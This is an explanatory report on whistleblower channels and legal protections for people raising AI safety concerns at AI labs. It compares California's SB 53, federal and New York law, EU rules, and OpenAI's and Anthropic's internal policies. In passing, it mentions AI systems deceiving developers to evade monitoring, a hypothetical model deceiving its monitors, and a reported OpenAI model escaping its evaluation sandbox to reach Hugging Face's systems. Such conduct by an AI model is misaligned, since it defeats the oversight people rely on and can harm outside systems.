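# Whistleblower Reporting Channels for AI Safety Incidents at AI Labs

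## What a reporting channel is and why AI labs have them

A reporting channel is a defined route for raising a concern about an organisation's conduct. Its rules set out who receives the concern, how it is submitted, and what the recipient must then do. At AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the users of these channels are mostly employees and contractors. Their concerns range from dangerous model behaviour to broken safety commitments and ordinary misconduct. An internal channel is a route inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. An external channel leads to an outside body, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. A reporter is anyone who raises a concern, whether or not that person legally counts as a whistleblower.

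Suppose an engineer learns that her lab released a model without running a safety test it had publicly promised. Her report has to pass through several steps before it can change anything. The first is admission, which depends on whether the channel's rules let her use it and cover this kind of concern. A contractor can't use a channel that is only for employees, and a channel for breaches of law may not cover a broken promise. The next step is receipt, when somebody responsible for the report actually has it and, in a good system, confirms this to her. In assessment, the recipient judges how serious and credible the concern is and decides who should take it up. Investigation means finding out what happened from documents, logs and interviews. In feedback, the recipient tells her what the investigators found and what the company did. Escalation moves the matter to somebody with more authority,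 for example from a compliance team to the board or from the company to a regulator. It can happen at any stage, often because an earlier step failed.

OpenAI (2026) says its employees can report to a manager, human resources, compliance or legal staff, or, since April 2024, an anonymous line. It says four teams handle reports of possible violations, and the board's audit committee may see certain issues. A company with a hotline still lacks most of a reporting channel if nobody has a duty to investigate the reports.

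### Reports from people, reports from companies, and their deadlines

A company may also have to report on itself. An incident report is the company's own notice to a government body that a defined AI incident has occurred. California requires one under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The duty falls on frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events:

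- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

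Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. A person can report a concern much earlier, such as when an engineer has seen a worrying test result but nothing has gone wrong yet. The Office must give both developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but it has to review only the developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

Reporting deadlines bind different parties. A company deadline limits the time a company has to report an incident. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and a company that misses the deadline risks a civil penalty. A handling deadline binds whoever receives a person's report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which sets 7 days for acknowledging a report and 3 months for giving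 substantive feedback. A reporter deadline binds the person who reports, and it often applies to a later complaint of retaliation rather than to the original concern. Ganz and Koch recommend that the law give people at least three years to bring a retaliation claim. An employee who waits longer than the statute allows loses the right to bring one.

### Why general whistleblower law fits AI labs badly

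Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing through certain routes. In the United States, Congress has protected private-sector workers through separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including railroads, food processing and securities, rather than through one general statute. The states have added their own laws. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier labs, because most of those labs are headquartered there. The section protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or inside the company, but not workers who report a serious danger that violates no law.

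That limit matters more in AI than in older industries, because legislators have written few rules about what a lab may build or release. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model will plan and execute cyberattacks if a user makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a determined prosecutor might find a charge that fits, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. But an employee who takes the results to a government agency before any disaster can't know whether the company has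 broken a law, or therefore whether it can legally fire her for the report.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that if an employee had spotted the risk in advance and warned a government body, her legal position would have been unclear.

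Trade secret law adds to the risk of reporting. Details of a model's dangerous capabilities may well be trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but LawAI points out that this applies only when the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore lose her job and be sued.

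Some statutes use a wider test. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and Illinois applies a similar standard to private employees. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that otherwise mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is also an exception. There are serious arguments against protecting disclosures of every danger. LawAI notes that a law protecting all disclosures about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring away one employee, and that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Both concerns are about where the information goes, so they are weak reasons to deny protection to a confidential report to an agency that can keep it secure.

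SB 53 has closed part of the gap. It protects some reports of catastrophic risk directly. It also requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large lab that departs from its published framework now breaks California law, so reporting the departure should count as reporting a violation under section 1102.5. That reasoning doesn't cover reports of dangers the framework doesn't mention.

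General law also fails to account for some features of work at a lab. Safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) raise risks as part of their jobs, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such routine speech was not whistleblowing. Labs also pay staff partly in equity, which makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch. An employer with control over that equity can use it to restrict what former staff say, and in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had tried to do this.

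### From exit agreements to published policies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements with very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses or lose their vested equity. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. According to the Vox report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and merely acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Some people had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, and most signed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known of the equity provision, though leaked documents carried his signature. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clauses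 from its exit papers and released most former employees from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85 per cent of what his family would otherwise have owned, and said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He still had the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

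On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind; six withheld their names, by TIME's count. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

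1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
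4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous reporting process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

That summer, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred disclosures to regulators. In October 2024, the company became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* judged the policy to be general, with few specific guarantees.

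Other labs said publicly that they had policies but did not publish them. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch founded, began a campaign to change that. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks each lab to publish at least its full policy (Level 1), and then evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation (Level 2). Of the six companies AIWI rated at the start, only OpenAI met Level 1 and none met Level 2. AIWI argues that people won't use a channel they don't know or trust. It bases this on interviews and an anonymous survey in which insiders often did not know or understand their own company's system. This evidence is suggestive, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns on the issue.

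AIWI also cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their companies. The figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem and people who gave up, but it indicates that many external reports begin as internal ones that failed to resolve the problem. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic would publish its whistleblowing policy within days, without a scandal like the one that preceded the publication of OpenAI's.

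### Rules that can speed reports or prevent them

Designers of reporting channels want reports to arrive early, contain usable detail, and reach someone who can act on them. Each of these aims can lead to a requirement that keeps some reports out. A short deadline may prompt some people to report sooner, but it may also exclude someone who took a year to understand what she had seen. Ganz and Koch would protect a disclosure regardless of how much time has passed since the wrongdoing. California's mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents collects the date, a description, and the reasons the event qualifies. An office needs such facts to sort reports, but an employee who has seen only one part of a project may not have them.

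Requiring people to use a particular route can also both help and deter reporting. LawAI suggests that a single government office, perhaps as the only legally protected recipient, would simplify reporting and ease companies' fears about their secrets. But if only reports to that office were protected, someone who distrusted it would have no protected way to report. Internal channels already face distrust, and one insider in AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. Deadlines for handling reports carry less risk of deterring people because they burden the recipient. Ganz and Koch consider the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to reporting, and promising a response counters that belief.

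Legislators have struck the balance in different places. In the United States:

- Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which long predates the AI laws, protects reports of legal violations in every industry.
- SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models* records, and joins incident reports by companies to protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risks.
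- New York's general whistleblower law, in its present broad form since January 2022, also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.
- Illinois has protected reports of such dangers under its Whistleblower Act since January 2025.
- The federal Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays and protects people who report securities violations, which can include an AI company's false statements to investors.

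In Europe:

- The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2021, protects people who report breaches of EU law.
- The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, widens the range of AI dangers that count as such breaches.
- The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, in effect since July 1999, covers dangers to health and safety as well as offences.

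Congress has not passed a law specific to AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect private-sector AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues judged the amendment the more likely of the two to reach a vote.

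## Who may report, and what they may report

A reporter must pass three tests to use a channel or to be legally protected for having used it. The person test concerns her relationship to the company, such as whether she is an employee or a contractor. The subject test concerns what she reports, which may have to be a breach of law, a danger of a certain size or a departure from company policy. The belief test concerns her grounds for the report, because people inside a lab rarely have proof of what they suspect. A reporter who fails any one test is excluded, so a law that covers many dangers can still leave out most of the people who would notice them.

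### California's two classes of employee

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives the widest reporting rights to a limited group, covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no law. They may also report violations of SB 53's rules on transparency and incidents. They can make either report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and the developer may not punish them for it.

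Other employees have only their existing rights under section 1102.5 to report violations of law. The new section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, expressly leaves those rights intact. Any employee can now report breaches of SB 53, including a departure from the company's safety framework. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also lists failing to report a critical safety incident and changing the framework without publishing a reason. Even an engineer who builds billing software may report these breaches, but neither section protects her if she reports only that she thinks the new model is dangerous.

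It is unclear how many people are in the covered class, because that depends on what counts as a critical safety incident, and SB 53 defines the term twice. One definition governs companies' incident reports, and the other is in the Labor Code. Both list the same four events, but for unauthorised access to model weights, property damage is enough under the Labor Code, while the company rules require death or injury. The Labor Code also refers to foundation models, meaning broadly trained general-purpose models of any size, not only those above the 10^26 threshold.

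LawAI points out that a broad reading of the property clause could cover anyone responsible for information security, since unauthorised access to weights can lead to a loss of property. On a narrow reading, the class might include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but the courts may have to settle the question, and an employee has to decide whether to report before they do. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

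Section 1107.1 also binds only frontier developers, and only large ones must provide an anonymous internal process. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count depended on what labs had disclosed about their training runs, so employees at other labs might not have been able to tell from public information which rules applied to them. California's Labor Code covers only employment governed by California law, which may exclude a lab's staff abroad.

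### Contractors and the case for a small class

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers contractors. LawAI regards this as a particularly serious limitation because labs often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and sometimes for management. Outside evaluation companies get no protection either, even if they take part in a government investigation. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the exclusion of consultants and external auditors. A contractor who has worked full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to do so before the court considered her report.

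One argument for a small class of eligible reporters is that their reports should be better informed. LawAI acknowledges that people whose jobs cover critical safety incidents are often the best placed to assess the risks. Better-informed reports would help the state agencies, which LawAI notes still need specialist expertise to evaluate what they receive. An office with few experts could waste much of their time on alarms from people who had misunderstood a test result.

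But this argument only weakly supports SB 53's restrictions based on job and employer. The law already requires reasonable cause, which excludes many badly informed reports whoever makes them. Job titles also don't reliably show what people know. An infrastructure engineer may be the only person to see that a model ran without its monitoring switched on, and a contract red-teamer may know more about a model's help with weapons than her manager does. If lawmakers wanted reports from people with direct knowledge, they could ask how the reporter knows what she claims, regardless of her job or employer.

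### The parts of a catastrophic risk

A covered employee also faces a demanding subject test. Unless she is reporting a violation, the danger she reports has to result from a catastrophic risk, and every part of that definition must hold:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and it comes from the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model.
- The developer's activity would materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
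- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 then excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. It leaves out risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and harm a model does in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still damaged people's health.

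Most criticism has focused on the 50-person threshold. LawAI calls it unprecedented and expects it to discourage reports, because AI risks are new and probabilistic and the harm they will cause is hard to calculate. LawAI reads the law to mean that a risk of 49 deaths would not be serious enough to report. That example slightly overstates the problem, since the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The threshold is also easier to meet because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, not proof that 51 people would be hurt. But she still has to estimate how many people could be harmed, and safety tests seldom provide that number. A test may show that a model gives useful help with a weapon without showing how many people the weapon would reach.

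The single-incident rule could exclude even larger harms. LawAI warns that the risk might not qualify if a model threatened hundreds of deaths through separate routes and at different times. LawAI also reads the list of conduct as leaving out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, however large. That reading is open to some dispute, because the wording depends on whether a human meaningfully supervises the conduct, not on who ordered it. Help with the four kinds of weapon counts even if a human is in charge throughout. The cyberattack model in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would probably be excluded on two grounds, because a user starts the attacks and the damage runs to tens of millions of dollars, far short of a billion.

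LawAI also objects that SB 53 does too little to protect early warnings. The law doesn't protect an employee who warns that a smaller critical safety incident is likely, for example that poor security could let an intruder alter a model's weights and injure one person. She could report the poor security if it breached the company's framework, which for a large developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights. Otherwise, the law may not protect her report until the incident has happened and the company has failed to report it.

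### Honest belief and reasonable belief

SB 53 sets a stricter belief test for protection from retaliation than for using the internal reporting channel. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously and internally if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a qualifying danger or violation. The ban on retaliation applies only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it does. SB 53 doesn't define good faith, but the term ordinarily means honesty. Reasonable cause depends on whether someone in the reporter's position, with the same evidence, could sensibly have reached the same conclusion.

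LawAI identified a gap between the standard for using the anonymous channel and the standard for protection against retaliation. Suppose a covered employee reads part of an evaluation log, honestly concludes that a model has deceived its monitors, and reports it through the anonymous channel. The next page of the log shows that the evaluators had instructed the model to behave that way. Her honest belief entitled her to use the channel. But if her manager works out who she is and dismisses her, she has a claim under section 1107.1 only if she had reasonable cause, and a court might find that she didn't because she should have read the next page.

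Each test is reasonable for its purpose. A company benefits from hearing weak signals, many of which it can check in an hour, and an employer can fairly object to being held liable over a belief with no basis. But an employee deciding whether to report cares mostly about protection, and being allowed to use the channel doesn't guarantee that she is protected. This is most often a problem for early warnings, which have the least evidence behind them. Anonymity helps only partly. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify reporters, especially if few people may use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying.

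### Laws without a casualty threshold

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Grassley introduced in 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify and covers a much wider range of people than California's law. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs, and applies to employers of any size. Sayidali and colleagues credit the later defence-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already listed them when it was introduced. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the reporter for work, so it does not protect an unpaid researcher who tests a model from outside. A red-teamer paid by a staffing company has a clear claim against that company if it retaliates, but a less certain claim against the lab.

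Three subjects qualify under S. 1792:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The security clause requires no injury or damage, so it would protect the kind of early warning that SB 53 can exclude. The danger clause is narrower than most summaries of the bill suggest, because the reporter has to allege a poor response to a danger. An employee who reports a danger to an agency the day they discover it may have no poor response to allege. A breach of SB 53 wouldn't qualify by itself either, because SB 53 is a state law.

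The bill protects reports of what the reporter "reasonably believes" to be a violation or a security vulnerability, although Luskin describes it as requiring only good faith. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill is still pending after Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator's objection can block.

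Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts applying the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in federal employment law have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The court would not protect warnings of harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions. For AI staff, this standard replaces a numerical threshold with a judgement about these factors. A red-teamer with transcripts of a model giving dangerous help has a strong case, while a researcher who fears what the next generation of models may do could fail on both likelihood and timing. Even so, the standard seems better suited to early reports than SB 53's, because an employee can often say what the danger is and why it is near but can seldom estimate casualties.

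New York already applies this standard to private employers through section 740 of its Labor Law, which also uses a reasonable-belief test. LawAI notes that the section covers contractors and that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The section applies to dangerous activity in any industry, so it covers AI without naming it. It has no equivalent of the federal bill's national security clause, but the more important limit for AI workers is that it is a New York law and many of the leading labs are in California.

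The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects the widest range of people. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises Article 4 as protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, job applicants, former employees, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. Article 4 also protects people who help someone report. Article 6 requires the reporter to have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when reported and fell within the Directive's scope.

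The Directive is stricter than New York law about what people may report. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, but not reports of dangers that involve no such breach. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to infringements of the Act. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, a report about an AI model had to relate to an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection, to be protected.

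The AI Act makes many dangers reportable indirectly. Its Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. A worker who reasonably suspects that a provider has neglected this duty can report it without having to estimate potential deaths. If the provider has met its duties but the model still worries her, the Directive doesn't help, though national law may. For example, OpenAI's appendix for Ireland lists actions that endanger health or safety as wrongdoing that people can report there, with no stated requirement that the actions break another law.

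### What OpenAI and Anthropic admit

A company can open its own channel to more people and subjects than the law requires, although the protection it promises is not statutory. OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, applies to employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" of outside workers, and anyone else who provides services to the company. The policy mentions former employees only in its European appendix. It covers misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaches of law or company policy and workplace dangers. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, new risks from a model's capabilities, and departures from its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling severe risks.

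OpenAI's policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". This seems stricter than requiring only honesty, but either belief is much easier to support with partial evidence than a forecast of mass casualties. The policy treats knowingly false reports as bad faith, but doesn't make clear how it treats someone who is honest but unreasonable. OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway.

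Two conditions in the policy could still slow a report. First, OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns formally when ordinary discussion is not addressing them, though they may use the formal channel at any time. Second, it asks outside workers to go first to their primary employer if a concern involves no OpenAI employee and is not an emergency. This instruction appears among the rules on misconduct, but an outside worker could easily apply it to a safety concern and report to a staffing company with no power over the model. OpenAI also handles a report differently depending on its label. It investigates an intentional breach of its AI policies as misconduct, whereas an AI safety concern leads to a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

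Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower range of concerns. Its channel is for reports of suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for assessing and containing severe risks from its models. AIWI, which reviewed the version Anthropic first published, stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy and that unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to allow reports from research partners and organisations that evaluate models. If so, the channel would be open to some of the outsiders whom California law does not protect.

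Anthropic's channel takes reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so what people may report changes whenever the company changes the RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the web page that records the changes, lists a complete rewrite in February 2026 and three further versions by the end of May, the last of which revised the threshold for producing new chemical and biological weapons. An employee may therefore see a serious danger that the current version doesn't address, and the published channel would not clearly accept a report about it. A revised reporting policy, which Anthropic released to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March, lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. This helps those who have seen something worrying but can't tell which rule it breaks.

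### A contract red-teamer and an attack that could kill 20 people

Suppose a large frontier developer in California hires a contractor to attack its new model before release. She finds that the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and she believes an attacker could use that help to kill about 20 people. She has transcripts and has told the project's manager, who intends to release the model without further safeguards. Her evidence that the model gives this help should satisfy a reasonable-belief test, so the outcome depends mainly on who she is and what counts as reportable.

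| Rule | Person | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Fails, unless a court treats her as an employee | Fails, unless she also expects at least 31 serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
| California's section 1102.5 | Fails for the same reason | Passes only if the release breaks a law, for example by departing from the lab's framework |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Passes if the lab pays her directly | Probably passes, because the manager has failed to respond to the danger |
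| New York's section 740 | Passes if New York law governs her work | Probably passes |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Passes if EU law governs her work | Passes if the lab has neglected a duty under the Act |
| OpenAI's policy, if she works there | Passes | Passes as an AI safety concern |
| Anthropic's policy, if she works there | Unclear | Passes only if the release would not comply with the RSP |

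If the lab had employed her to do the same work, she would almost certainly be a covered employee, since red-teaming is a way of assessing risk. She could then report any breach of SB 53, but she still could not report a danger to 20 people as a catastrophic risk. If she remained a contractor and expected 60 deaths, the risk would be large enough to report, but she would not be a covered employee. She could show the transcripts to a covered colleague, who could report in his own name if he too had reasonable cause to believe that the risk exceeded the threshold.

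The threshold also affects what a careful employee reports and when. She might fairly think that a weapon able to kill 20 people in one place could injure many more in another, and the law gives her a reason to emphasise the larger estimate. She might also delay her report while she looks for evidence for that estimate. New York's standard gives her less reason to do either, because she can report the 20 deaths she expects.

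## How a lab handles an internal report

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable" process for reporting internally and anonymously, according to the text on FindLaw. The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

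SB 53 requires monthly updates to the reporter. A company can't update an anonymous reporter unless its channel carries messages in both directions, so a suggestion box or a one-way web form would not be enough. The law leaves most of the remaining procedure to the company. It sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and it doesn't specify who should investigate or what they need to know about AI. A company that sent a reporter twelve messages in a year, each stating that the investigation was continuing, might satisfy the monthly requirement. The reporter's best objection would be that such a process isn't "reasonable", a word the law doesn't define.

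Quarterly sharing makes it harder for a compliance team to bury a report, because the directors should see it even if the team has dismissed it. The exception for accused officers only removes the duty to send them the report. It doesn't expressly forbid the company to send it anyway, or to let an accused officer's subordinate investigate. Sharing also increases the risk that someone will recognise the reporter, because SB 53 refers to the disclosures themselves, not to summaries, and the details of a technical complaint might identify its author.

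Illinois's SB 315 has a matching requirement for an anonymous channel with monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies on safety in the index twice a year.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026, still the current version on its website in July, has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI (2026) describes these steps:

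1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the security lawyers. It may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.
3. The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or the team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.
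5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, it gives her an update within 30 days of her report.
7. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

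These times are shorter than the 7 days and 3 months in the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, although the 30-day promise covers only an update and an investigation may last longer. The fifth step, involving a manager, is the most questionable for a safety report. If the report is about a model launch, the manager may be the person who wanted the launch, and OpenAI mentions a check for conflicts only when it assigns the report. Involving a manager makes sense in a harassment case, where the manager has to impose the discipline.

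OpenAI gives an AI safety concern a different kind of review, which it doesn't regard as a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject-matter experts consider whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people have taken part, or they may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline in this review for acknowledging the concern or giving an interim update, and it promises anonymous reporters only that Compliance will tell them when the review has ended.

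Misconduct investigations and safety reviews examine different aspects of the same event. Suppose an engineer learns that her lab released a model without a promised safety test. Misconduct investigators would examine whether skipping the test broke a law or policy, while safety reviewers would examine whether the people who skipped it had the authority and the information to do so. If executives knew about the missing test and accepted the risk, the review could end without anyone judging whether they were right to accept it.

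OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this design, since researchers often disagree in good faith about what a test result means, and a compliance officer is badly placed to settle the question. But a reporter most needs a fresh judgement when leaders have knowingly accepted a risk she thinks is too high. Escalation may not provide one either. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and it recommends removing that power.

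SB 53's monthly updates don't fit easily into either procedure. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate process for accusations against senior leaders, though OpenAI may do all of this in practice. Suppose a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk on 1 March. If OpenAI treats it as a report of misconduct, the policy entitles her to an update by 31 March and then nothing more until the matter closes. If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern, the policy doesn't promise her even that first update. In both cases, SB 53 gives her a right to an update every month, provided she used the anonymous process the law requires.

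SB 53 requires updates on both a company's investigation and the actions it has taken. OpenAI could argue that its review isn't an investigation and so has no investigation status to report. That argument looks weak, because the company would still have to report its actions, and it can't escape a statutory duty by renaming its inquiry. A more likely problem is that an employee who has read only the policy won't know she can ask for an update.

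An employee's choice of words may also matter. A departure from the Preparedness Framework fits both of OpenAI's labels, since it is a safety concern under the policy and, for a large frontier developer, a breach of SB 53. An employee who writes that she believes the company has broken SB 53 therefore has a stronger claim to an investigation and the 30-day update than one who reports the same facts as a safety concern.

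Despite these gaps, AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. OpenAI expanded it from 3 pages to 13, and AIWI found that it wholly or partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent the company about the earlier version. One of the main improvements was putting the Compliance team in charge of coordination instead of relying heavily on lawyers whose duty is to protect the company. However, AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and the executives. It also found no way for a reporter to appeal an outcome or take a case directly to the board's safety committee.

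### Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels for AI safety: an emergency alert system for incidents that involve harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP. The separation makes sense because someone who sees an attack in progress needs an on-call engineer rather than a formal case. The published reporting policy governs only the anonymous channel.

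Under the December 2025 version of Anthropic's reporting policy, anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other companies, and then to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that a report about the officer himself went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026 and restated its main commitments on handling reports in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026.

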